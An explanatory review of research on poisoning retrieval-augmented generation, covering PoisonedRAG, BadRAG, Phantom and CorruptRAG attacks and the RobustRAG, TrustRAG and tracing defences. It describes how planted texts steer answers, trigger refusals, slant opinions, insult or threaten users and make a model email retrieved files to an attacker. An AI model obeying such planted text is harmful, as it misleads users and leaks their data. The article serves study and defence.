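# PoisonedRAG and the research on poisoning retrieval-augmented generation that followed it

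## PoisonedRAG and the corpus poisoning attack before it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up texts relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. Developers use it because a language model on its own lacks information newer than its training data, has gaps in specialist fields and sometimes invents facts. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity both use RAG. However, anyone who can add a text to the sources a system searches can try to change its answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this by hiding five false texts per question among millions of genuine ones, and they got the answer they wanted about nine times in ten. Zou and colleagues presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, by which time other researchers were already building on it.

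A RAG system searches a collection of texts called the knowledge database, or corpus, to answer questions. A model called the retriever first turns the question and every text into vectors, which are lists of numbers meant to capture meaning, and scores each text by how similar its vector is to the question's. The score of text T for question Q is usually the dot product f(Q) · g(T), where f and g are the retriever's encoders for questions and texts. The language model then receives the k highest-scoring texts, called the top-k (k is commonly five), along with the question and an instruction to answer from those texts.

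Neither step checks whether a text is true. The retriever measures how similar a text is to the question, and a false statement about OpenAI can be as similar to a question about OpenAI as a true one.

### Who can add a text

Some databases are easier for an outsider to add texts to than others. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, post fake news or host a website that a crawler will collect, and that an insider could add texts to a company's private documents. For Wikipedia, they rely on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied training data rather than RAG. Datasets built from Wikipedia come from periodic snapshots, so an attacker who can predict when a page will be copied can edit it just beforehand. If a volunteer later corrects the page, the snapshot still contains the edit. Zou and colleagues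 quote the paper's conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that research on RAG poisoning, including PoisonedRAG, assumes the attacker can write to the document store, which is often unrealistic when the store is proprietary or curated. Write access is easier to get on the open web. They ran 176 questions through three open deep-research agents, systems that make many web searches and write up a report, and found that 17–23% of the addresses the agents fetched were pages that users write, such as Reddit threads. Futurism reported in 2026 that a journalist named Germain had posted an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters on his own blog, with himself at the top. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI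 Overviews were repeating it, though Anthropic's Claude was not. This was close to the easiest case for an attacker, because no true text on the subject existed to compete with his post.

### Attacking the retriever alone

Four months before PoisonedRAG, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked only the first step, retrieval, in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Earlier attacks on search systems had mostly edited a passage to rank higher for one or a few questions. Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that a retriever would return for questions the attacker had never seen. They grouped a large set of training questions by similarity and built one short passage per group, adjusting its words until its vector scored highly against the whole group. They counted the attack as successful on a new question if at least one of these passages appeared in the top 20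 results.

Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, a single passage succeeded on 84.2% of test questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark whose answers come from Wikipedia, and fifty passages succeeded on 99.4%. When added to databases from unrelated fields, the same fifty succeeded on 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of those from the forum site Quora, but the rate was lower for collections of arguments (69.6%) and scientific papers (76.1%).

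Those figures are for Contriever. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs were harder to attack. With fifty planted passages, the attack succeeded on 34.3% of Natural Questions questions against ANCE and 18.8% against a version of DPR, and it needed 500 passages to succeed on more than half of the questions against every retriever. Success here means only that the retriever returned a planted passage; no language model then used it to answer the question.

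The attack had other limits. The passages were incoherent, and GPT-2, a small and old language model, could distinguish them from Wikipedia text almost perfectly by how improbable they were. They also rarely worked on retrievers other than the one they were built against. They succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a close relative of that retriever, and never on a different family or on BM25, a much older method that scores texts by the words they share with the question. An attacker would therefore need to know which retriever the target runs and have a copy of it.

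The attack works partly because the retriever scores passages by dot product, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. A passage's vector can't point in the same direction as thousands of different questions, but a very long vector can still score well against many of them. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of passage vectors, the attack's success rate against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%.

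Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the experiments and found the results largely reproducible, except on a further-trained version of Contriever. There, an attack with one passage succeeded on 48.4% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. Li and colleagues suspected a typing error in the original and wrote to ask, but received no reply. A single typing error would not explain the difference, because their figures for that retriever are also far higher with ten and fifty passages, and on a second dataset. If the new figures are right, the original paper understated how vulnerable that retriever is.

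Li and colleagues also confirmed the attack's main weakness, which is that passages built for one retriever mostly scored 0.0% on another. The attack was less effective against newer retrievers, and vector length again seems to be involved. In a variant that used no training questions, passages built against Contriever had vectors five times as long as normal ones (8.51 against 1.69), while those built against the more recent Dragon+ had vectors only slightly longer than usual. Li and colleagues did cut the time to build a passage from four hours to 15 minutes.

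### The two conditions

The attacker in PoisonedRAG has a more specific goal. He picks a target question and a target answer, the false reply he wants the system to give. In the paper's example, a user asks "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook, the head of Apple at the time. He cannot read the knowledge database or query the language model. He can only add a few texts to the database for each question, five by default. In the black-box setting he also has no access to the retriever, while in the white-box setting he knows its internal parameters, as he would if the system used a publicly released retriever.

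Zou and colleagues argue that a poisoned text must meet two conditions to work. The retrieval condition is that the text is among the top-k texts retrieved for the target question. The generation condition is that the text, once retrieved, leads the model to the target answer. They test this second condition by giving the model only that text and checking whether it produces the target answer, which is "Tim Cook" in their example.

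Each condition is easy to meet alone. A text that repeats the question about OpenAI's CEO will score well with the retriever, but it contains nothing to make the model answer "Tim Cook". A fluent false report of Cook's move to OpenAI would convince the model, but the model never receives it if genuine texts about OpenAI outrank it. The two conditions can also conflict, since making a text more like the question may dilute its false claim. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each poisoned text two parts, one for each condition, and made sure that neither interfered with the other.

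### What the original experiment found

PoisonedRAG tested its attack on 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three benchmarks: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts from more than one text) and MS-MARCO (built from web pages). Their databases held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts respectively. GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer for each question, and the attack added five poisoned texts to the database to support it. The main measure was the attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

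With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, Contriever as the retriever and k set to five, the black-box ASR was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. With seven other models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2, it was between 88% and 98%. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are best read as historical. Knowing the retriever's parameters hardly helped. The white-box ASR with PaLM 2 was 97%, 94% and 90% on the same three datasets. The attack had almost no effect on other questions. In the black-box setting, the retriever returned a poisoned text for 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions, and none of the answers changed as a result.

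One feature of this set-up flatters the attack. With five poisoned texts and five places in the top-k, the poisoned texts could crowd out everything else, and mostly they did, taking 96% of the places on Natural Questions, all of them on HotpotQA and 89% on MS-MARCO. The model seldom had to choose between a true text and a false one. The authors tested that choice separately, by fixing how many of the five retrieved texts were poisoned:

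| Poisoned texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The attack still succeeded about half the time with one false text against four others, which is arguably more worrying than the 97% success rate. This result also gave later researchers an obvious goal of building an attack that needs only one text.

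The score is approximate. A program counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the system's reply, so PoisonedRAG also reports a manual count of the replies on Natural Questions for five of the models. In the black-box setting, the manual count raised PaLM 2 from 97% to 98% but lowered GPT-4 from 97% to 92% and GPT-3.5 from 92% to 87%. The largest gap between the two counts was eight points, in the white-box setting. The program made errors in both directions. GPT-4 once credited the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer, and the program counted this as a success. It counted "two seasons" as a failure because the target answer was the numeral 2. These errors don't change the overall result, but they mean that differences of a few points between models matter little.

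The attack succeeded less often against more elaborate systems. Self-RAG and CRAG, two RAG designs that assess the quality or relevance of retrieved texts, brought the black-box ASR down to between 73% and 87%. Against an agent, which reasons in steps and decides what to search for, the ASR was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG does not explain the agent results, but a plausible reason is that an agent writes its own search queries, whereas the poisoned texts target the wording of the original question. A large database alone gave no protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the ASR stayed between 94% and 100%.

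### Was it the first?

Zou and colleagues call PoisonedRAG the first "knowledge corruption attack" on RAG, and they compared it with earlier methods. Passages made with the corpus poisoning method of Zhong and colleagues took 97% to 100% of the retrieved places, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 1% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 3% on MS-MARCO. The passages were gibberish, so they reached the model but rarely made it give the attacker's answer. The earlier attack was therefore not already doing what PoisonedRAG does. GCG, a jailbreaking method by Andy Zou (a different researcher from Wei Zou, PoisonedRAG's first author), failed because the retriever never returned its texts, and its ASR was 1–2%.

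PoisonedRAG also compares its attack with a stronger baseline, plain disinformation, which keeps only the part of each poisoned text that carries the false claim and drops the part that serves retrieval. The ASR was 69% on Natural Questions and 57% on MS-MARCO, where these texts made up only about half and a third of the retrieved passages, respectively. On HotpotQA it was 100%, one point above the full attack, so a false passage on the right subject was enough there without the retrieval component.

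Others had already studied false passages of that kind. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) added some 10,000 fake passages aimed at chosen questions to a million Wikipedia paragraphs. The share of questions that their best system answered exactly right fell from 62.3% to 29.5%. Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023) came closer to PoisonedRAG, nine months before it, in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write one false document per question in support of a false answer fixed in advance, and added the documents to a corpus of 21 million passages. One of the systems they tested was GPT-3.5 answering from ten retrieved passages, which is effectively RAG. In the worst case, its accuracy fell from 28.2% to 3.5% with BM25, the keyword search on which Zhong and colleagues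 had scored zero. Ordinary false prose shares words with the question, so an attacker can get keyword search to retrieve it without knowing anything about the retriever.

These two studies mainly measured lost accuracy, whereas PoisonedRAG measures how often the system gives the particular answer the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues also stated the two conditions explicitly and built texts to meet both. These contributions appear to be new, but the broader idea of planting a false document to mislead a question-answering system about a chosen question was already in print, and PoisonedRAG cites the 2023 study as a source for its disinformation baseline.

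### The defences the authors tried

Zou and colleagues tested four defences and judged all of them insufficient. In the first, paraphrasing, GPT-4 reworded each target question five ways before the search so that texts built for the original wording might no longer match. The black-box ASR fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. A good retriever is supposed to treat two wordings of one question alike, so it still found most of the poisoned texts.

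PoisonedRAG then tested filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. A similar check had easily detected the incoherent text of Zhong and colleagues. PoisonedRAG's false claims, however, are fluent prose written by GPT-4, and any threshold strict enough to catch most of the poisoned texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. Duplicate filtering removes only exact copies, and the five poisoned texts for each question all differed, so the ASR stayed the same to the percentage point.

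Retrieving more texts worked better. At k = 50, five poisoned texts can make up at most a tenth of what the model receives, and on HotpotQA the black-box ASR dropped from 99% to 41%. PoisonedRAG presents this as a failure because the attack still succeeded on about two questions in five, the longer input takes more computation to process, and an attacker can respond by adding more texts. Those objections are fair, but this was still the largest reduction from any defence in the paper. Yikang Pan and colleagues had found that giving the model more passages barely helped, although they compared much smaller numbers of passages when GPT-3.5 was the reader.

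All four are general-purpose checks that take little compute, and none compares the retrieved texts' claims with one another or examines where the texts came from. PoisonedRAG describes the black-box version of its attack as straightforward and easy to implement, and suggests that it could serve as a baseline for more advanced attacks. For future work, it proposes building texts with several target questions in mind and finding new defences.

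## Attack experiments that built on PoisonedRAG

Other researchers soon used PoisonedRAG as a baseline for their own attacks. By August 2026 it was established enough that *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, used it as one of several starting points for its literature search. Researchers proposing new attacks often complain that PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to pick the question in advance and that it plants several texts for each question.

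### BadRAG: attacking a topic

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *BadRAG* that an attacker cannot anticipate every wording of a question. In their example, a text built for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" fails if the user asks who holds the position of CEO at OpenAI. They report no test of this claim, which conflicts with PoisonedRAG's paraphrasing test, in which most attacks still succeeded.

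The complaint is much stronger for different questions on the same subject. PoisonedRAG's texts almost never reach those, so an attacker who wanted to influence every answer about a politician would have to plant texts for each question separately. Xue and colleagues also pointed out that PoisonedRAG targets short factual answers, which the model mostly copies from the poisoned text. A request such as "Analyze Trump's immigration policy" has no single answer to plant.

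BadRAG replaces the target question with triggers, which are words or phrases that activate the attack when they appear in any question. The triggers are drawn from a topic, such as "Trump", "red states" and "pro-life" for the Republican Party. The retriever must return a planted passage for questions that contain any of these triggers, and for no others. One passage can't cover a whole topic because the vectors of questions with different triggers aren't similar enough, and a separate passage for every trigger would mean planting a great many. Xue and colleagues therefore built one passage for each group of similar triggers. With ten passages made this way, the retriever returned a planted passage for 98.2% of triggered questions on Natural Questions, compared with 29.6% for ten passages built without the grouping.

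This flexibility requires the attacker to have a copy of the retriever, which PoisonedRAG's black-box setting does not. The results also depend heavily on the retriever. Against Contriever, a planted passage ranked first for 98–100% of triggered questions and at most 0.21% of others. Against DPR it ranked first for 14–23% of triggered questions, and against ANCE for 16–64%. DPR and ANCE were each hardest to attack on the dataset they had been trained on. The abstract gives only the Contriever figure.

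For these retrieval tests, Xue and colleagues inserted triggers at random into existing questions, which is not how people write. The paper describes ten passages as 0.04% of the corpus. That is right for a collection of about 23,000 passages, such as one of the smaller ones it used, but Natural Questions has 2.6 million, and ten passages are about 0.0004% of that. Either the percentage is wrong and the attack needs a smaller share of the corpus than the paper claims, or the experiment used a much smaller database, which made retrieval easier.

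One of BadRAG's two aims, once a passage has been retrieved, is to make the system refuse to answer. A plain instruction to ignore the retrieved texts produced refusals only 2.4% of the time, so Xue and colleagues exploited the model's safety training by leading it to treat ordinary retrieved texts as private. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 then refused 74.6% of triggered questions, up from almost none, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Claude 3 Opus refused 99.5%. Xue and colleagues attribute this to Claude's stronger safety training, which would mean that more cautious models are easier to push into refusing. This is plausible, but they tested only three models.

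The other aim is to slant the answers to open-ended questions. For this they planted genuine news articles chosen for being one-sided. The share of GPT-4's answers that were negative rose from 0.2% to 72.0% for questions about Donald Trump and from 3.0% to 79.2% for TikTok. It rose less, from zero to 29.7%, for questions with the trigger "Chinese". When they planted hostile passages written for the attack instead, only 4.2% of answers in the Trump test were negative, apparently because the model gave those passages little weight. ChatGPT wrote the 300 questions on each topic and also rated the tone of the answers, so the percentages depend on its ratings. Still, the changes are too large to be explained by lenient rating. The results also suggest that fact-checking would not be enough to stop this kind of attack, since the planted claims can all be true.

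### Phantom: one document and one trigger

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) made both complaints about PoisonedRAG in *Phantom*. They wanted a single document that would affect the answer to any question containing a chosen word, such as a brand or a celebrity's name. Their main scenario is an assistant that runs on someone's computer and searches that person's own files. An attacker can add a document to those files by emailing it or getting the user to download it, which is easier than getting write access to a curated database.

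A document can go unretrieved until a question contains a trigger, such as the word "Xbox", because the trigger shifts the question's vector. If the shift is large and consistent enough, the document can outrank genuine texts for questions with the trigger and rank below them for all other questions. A trigger is usable if some document vector v satisfies f(q) · v > s(q) for every question q that contains the trigger, and f(q) · v < s(q) for every question that doesn't. Here f(q) is the question's vector, and s(q) is the score of the lowest-ranked text that the system still retrieves for it. Documents that only repeated the trigger many times never appeared in the top five, since the retriever responds to the meaning of the whole question.

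Many words don't shift the vector enough for the attack to work. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words taken from real search queries, and the attack succeeded at most once for roughly half of them. The brands and celebrities in their main experiments may therefore be favourable cases.

Phantom's document also differs from PoisonedRAG's texts in that it contains a command to the model rather than a false fact. The command is meant to make the model do one of five things: refuse to answer, express a biased opinion, abuse the user, reveal the retrieved texts or misuse a tool. If the model's safety training blocks the command, the attacker adds text to overcome that training. The main tests used Contriever as the retriever, with a database of more than eight million passages and 25 real questions per trigger. Each experiment was repeated three times.

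| Aim | Language models | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Gemma 2B and 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B | 67–100% |
| Express hatred of the brand or person | the same four | 80–96% |
| Insult the user | Vicuna 7B | 52% |
| Threaten the user with death | Llama 3 8B | 28% |
| Email the retrieved texts to the attacker | Llama 3 8B | 64% |

The paper measures how closely the output matched the retrieved texts when the attack tried to make the model reveal them in its answer, but gives no success rate for this attack. Vicuna copied large portions word for word, while Llama 3 and Gemma were more resistant.

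The refusal figures overstate the attack's effect. The two Gemma models refused about half of the questions even without an attack, and for questions about Spotify the attack raised Gemma 7B's refusal rate only from 57% to 67%. The opinion figures can also mislead, because Llama 3 often opened with the hateful sentence and then answered the question helpfully. That would embarrass a company whose product did it, but it is much milder than BadRAG's slanted answers. Insults, threats and emails each had only one trigger. Phantom reports how often the poisoned document failed to appear when the trigger was present, but not how often it appeared without the trigger, although the design is meant to control both.

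Larger models resisted the attack better. Chaudhari and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only on refusal, the easiest of the five aims. They could not tailor the document to these models, whose parameters are secret. The attack succeeded on 51–68% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11–25% with GPT-4, but the paper doesn't report how often either model refuses without an attack. The abstract says the attack transfers to GPT-4, which somewhat overstates this result. BadRAG's much higher refusal rate with GPT-4 may be due to its method, which gives the model a reason to refuse instead of ordering it to, as Phantom does.

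The last experiment was on a real product, NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, which lets owners of the company's graphics cards run RAG over their own files. NVIDIA does not disclose which retriever it uses, so Chaudhari and colleagues designed their documents to target Contriever. They added one file to the application's default collection of gaming articles, with "Xbox" as the trigger. The application ranked the file first, and its answers to questions about Xbox expressed hatred of it. In a second test, they loaded about 50,000 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and used "credit" as the trigger. The application then printed the emails it had retrieved.

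These tests show that the attack can work on a commercial system, but the paper presents them as screenshots and gives no success rate. They are also hard to reconcile with its own findings about other retrievers. A document built for Contriever appeared in the top five results 16% of the time with a further-trained version of Contriever, and never with DPR or ANCE. The attack may have worked on NVIDIA's system because its retriever resembles Contriever, or because the collections were much smaller and the planted file had less competition. Chaudhari and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA.

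### CorruptRAG: outnumbered by correct texts

Baolei Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, returned to PoisonedRAG's original goal of getting one false answer to one question. They object that PoisonedRAG works only when the poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that support the correct answer. Planting that many takes effort and makes detection more likely. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question.

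CorruptRAG meets the retrieval condition in the same way as PoisonedRAG but meets the generation condition differently. PoisonedRAG's text asserts the false answer and mostly ignores the true one, while CorruptRAG's text also discredits the true answer so that the model will disregard the genuine texts retrieved with it. The attacker must therefore know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG does not require, though this is no obstacle for most factual questions. One version of the attack uses fixed wording, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the text as more natural prose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewritten version will also mislead the system on related questions, but they give only an example, without a success rate.

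They gave every attack one text per question and five places in the top-k. The results on Natural Questions were:

| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| Planted instruction | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |

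The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.33 for retrieval, which is the highest possible score when there is one poisoned text and the system retrieves five texts, though it is lower than the 0.96 in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. F1 combines precision, the share of retrieved texts that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned texts that the system retrieves. In this setup, precision is at most 1/5 = 0.2, and recall is 1 if the system retrieves the poisoned text. F1 is then 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33. For k retrieved texts, the maximum is 2/(k + 1). Recall is the more useful measure here, and it was 0.98 for CorruptRAG and 0.99 for PoisonedRAG. The system nearly always retrieved the poisoned text in both attacks, so the difference in ASR comes from what the model did with it.

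PoisonedRAG's score of 54% is close to the 48% that Zou and colleagues had measured with PaLM 2 when one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have reproduced the attack faithfully. However, they used only a fifth of its usual number of texts, and planted instructions, an older and cruder technique, beat it with all four models. CorruptRAG's lead over planted instructions is smaller, at only two or three points on HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini. Its main advantage over them is that it is harder to detect. When GPT-4o-mini checked the retrieved Natural Questions texts for explicit instructions, it caught 95% of the planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

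PoisonedRAG's own results don't settle whether the objection about outnumbering is correct. With two poisoned texts against three clean ones, the ASR was still 76% on Natural Questions, which seems to refute the objection taken literally. But a clean text doesn't necessarily give the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the top five texts for 50 Natural Questions queries and found that most queries had fewer than three relevant texts. Two poisoned texts may thus have matched or outnumbered the correct ones even when they were a minority of the five. PoisonedRAG's lower ASR with 50 retrieved texts is ambiguous for the same reason, as many of the additional texts may have been irrelevant.

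Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by adding five texts supporting the correct answer to the database for each question and doubling the number retrieved to ten. PoisonedRAG's ASR, with one poisoned text, fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA and from 69% to 17% on MS-MARCO. CorruptRAG's two versions stayed between 72% and 81%. The objection doesn't hold in every case, since PoisonedRAG occasionally succeeded even here, but it identifies a real weakness. A false text that merely asserts its claim usually fails against several true ones. Zhang and colleagues present the added texts as a defence, but a defender would have to know in advance which questions an attacker will choose and what the right answers are, so the experiment is more useful as a test of attacks.

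CorruptRAG also withstood the most effective defence in the PoisonedRAG paper, which was to retrieve more texts. Its success rate stayed about the same as the number retrieved rose from five to 30. Adding genuine texts offers little protection if one poisoned text can discredit all the others.

The scoring also differs from PoisonedRAG's. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether a reply gave the target answer, instead of searching for the answer's exact words. PoisonedRAG's ASR on MS-MARCO was 58% by word search, 69% by the model judge and 73% by human readers. For the fixed-wording version of CorruptRAG, the figures were 89%, 92% and 92%. The change was therefore fair to PoisonedRAG, since the original scoring method would have exaggerated CorruptRAG's lead.

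### Multi-step questions and images

Later work applied the same idea to other kinds of questions and databases. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) again used a single document, this time to attack questions that require combining several facts, and reported higher success rates than earlier attacks across six language models. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) extended knowledge poisoning to multimodal RAG, which uses images as well as text.

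## Defences: a proved guarantee, filtering and tracing

The four defences in the PoisonedRAG paper were general-purpose checks, but researchers have since built defences specifically for poisoned databases. RobustRAG comes with a mathematical proof that, for some questions, no attack within a stated limit can make the answer wrong. TrustRAG removes suspicious texts before the model answers, and is supported by experiments rather than a proof. Traceback finds the texts that caused a wrong answer, so it can start only once someone has noticed the error.

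### RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so a single poisoned passage can change how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. CorruptRAG's poisoned text, for example, works by discrediting the genuine texts retrieved with it, but RobustRAG by default never gives the model both together.

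The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system can combine the answers by majority vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, and an attacker has replaced the lowest-ranked genuine one with a poisoned one. If five of the nine clean passages lead the model to answer A, three to B and one to C, then A is ahead by two votes. The poisoned passage adds only one vote, which can raise B to four at most, so A still wins. If the clean passages had split five to four, the attacker could have forced a tie, and there would be no guarantee. In general, k′ poisoned passages cannot overturn a lead of more than k′ votes. This holds whatever the poisoned passages contain, so a cleverer attack cannot later undermine the result, as it could with an ordinary test.

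Xiang and colleagues report certified robust accuracy, the share of test questions that the system provably answers correctly whatever the poisoned passages contain. They used RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, and allowed one poisoned passage in ten. With the small open model Mistral 7B, certified robust accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 71%, compared with 81% accuracy without an attack.

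RobustRAG has a keyword version for free-text answers, where voting doesn't work because a program would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. It extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then answers the question from these keywords, without seeing the passages. The threshold is min(0.2n, 3), where n is the number of passages from which the model could give an answer. If all ten passages produce one, the threshold is 2.

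With a threshold of 2 and one poisoned passage, every keyword falls into one of three groups:

- A word found in two or more clean answers always stays, because the attacker cannot lower its count.
- A word found in no clean answer never gets through, because the poisoned passage can raise its count only to one. This blocks a false name that only the attacker's text contains.
- A word found in exactly one clean answer is open to the attacker, who can supply the second count or withhold it.

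Xiang and colleagues then run the model on every combination of the open words, together with the words that always stay. If the answer is correct every time, the question counts as certified. With more than about 15 open words, there are too many combinations to check, so they count the question as uncertified. The guarantee also depends on enough passages being useful. With only four clean answers and one poisoned one, the threshold falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1, so a false word from the poisoned answer can get through.

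On RealtimeQA's short-answer questions, the keyword version with Mistral 7B had a clean accuracy of 71% and a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG scored 69% without an attack and had no certified accuracy. On Natural Questions, the keyword version had 61% clean and 26% certified accuracy. The proof therefore covers only about half of the questions the system normally gets right, though the others may also withstand an attack.

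A second version is better suited to long answers, which lose too much information when reduced to keywords. As the model writes, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) when reading each passage separately. A probability can't exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can change the gap between the two leading tokens by at most 1. If the clean passages favour the leading token by more than that at every step, the answer cannot change. For long texts, when the gap is small, the system uses the token that the model would have chosen without any passages. On RealtimeQA's short-answer questions, this version's certified accuracy was 37%, about the same as the keyword version's, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 62%.

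Xiang and colleagues also tested RobustRAG against attacks. They report in their introduction that it cut attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%, but only planted instructions exceeded 90%. PoisonedRAG-style attacks, with one poisoned passage in ten, succeeded 37–86% of the time against ordinary RAG and 0–15% against RobustRAG. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, the keyword version of RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 15% and raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 72%.

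The guarantee holds only when useful clean passages outnumber poisoned ones. With five poisoned passages in ten, certified accuracy was zero. PoisonedRAG's default of five poisoned texts in a top five is therefore well outside what the proof covers. Xiang and colleagues argue that a small number of poisoned passages is realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top-ranked sites. The argument is weaker for a database that any user can add documents to, or for an obscure question that only one or two genuine pages answer.

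The certification procedure also needs the correct answer and the clean passages, so it can evaluate the system on a test set but can't determine whether a live answer is safe. Reading passages separately has drawbacks too. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, and Xiang and colleagues leave to future work questions that require combining facts from several passages.

### TrustRAG: filtering, then checking against the model's own knowledge

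*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence meant to work even when most of the retrieved texts are poisoned. Majority voting fails in that case, so TrustRAG looks for signs that some of the texts have a common origin.

TrustRAG's first stage uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the retrieved texts into two groups by the similarity of their vectors, and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. This relies on the poisoned texts for a question resembling one another more than genuine texts do. PoisonedRAG's texts do, since one language model wrote them all to support the same false answer. If only one retrieved text is poisoned, removing its group could discard genuine texts. TrustRAG therefore also measures how many words the texts in a group share and keeps the group if the overlap is low, deliberately leaving a lone poisoned text for the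 second stage.

In that stage, the model first writes out information from its training that is relevant to the question. It compares this with the remaining texts, groups those that agree and discards any that seem irrelevant or malicious. It then answers from either its training or the texts, whichever it rates as more reliable. This can work only if its training covered the subject.

Zhou and colleagues tested both stages against PoisonedRAG with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The ASR on Natural Questions was:

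| Poisoned texts | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering provides most of the protection when there are several poisoned texts, and the model's own knowledge provides most of it when there is only one. On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, the ASR with both stages was between 4% and 18%, and it was again highest with a single poisoned text. Filtering does little harm to accuracy when there is no attack. On Natural Questions, the first stage alone lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, but both stages together raised it to 82%. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

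That rise in accuracy points to the main weakness in the evidence, which is that Llama 3.1 8B could often answer the questions without retrieval. It could answer 70% of the Natural Questions items and 75% of the MS-MARCO ones this way, but only 38% of those in HotpotQA, where a single poisoned text succeeded most often, at 18%. RAG matters most when the model can't answer on its own. In the RobustRAG experiments, for example, Llama 2 could answer just 2% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions without retrieval. TrustRAG's tests included no dataset of that kind, and its results on one would probably be worse, at least against a single poisoned text.

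An attacker could also make the poisoned texts less alike. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with another model, Mistral Nemo 12B, by varying the texts' style, logic and meaning. With five poisoned texts, the ASR rose from 1% to 8%. An ASR of 8% is still low for the whole system, but they reported results only for the two stages together, so the model's own knowledge may have made up for a less effective filter.

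The comparisons with rival defences need some caution. In the results for different numbers of poisoned texts, all eleven figures for Astute RAG on MS-MARCO are identical to those for InstructRAG on HotpotQA, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error. TrustRAG's own figures are not affected. A later system, *SeCon-RAG* (2025), keeps the two-stage design but filters texts by the entities and relations they mention, then checks for contradictions before the model answers.

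### Tracing the texts behind a wrong answer

If an attack gets past these defences, the operator needs to find and delete the poisoned texts, or the system will keep giving the same wrong answer. Baolei Zhang, who led the work on CorruptRAG, also led two studies of this problem. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RAGForensics. It needs a question and the wrong answer it received, which a user might report through a feedback button. It also needs full access to the knowledge database, but not to the parameters of the retriever or the language model.

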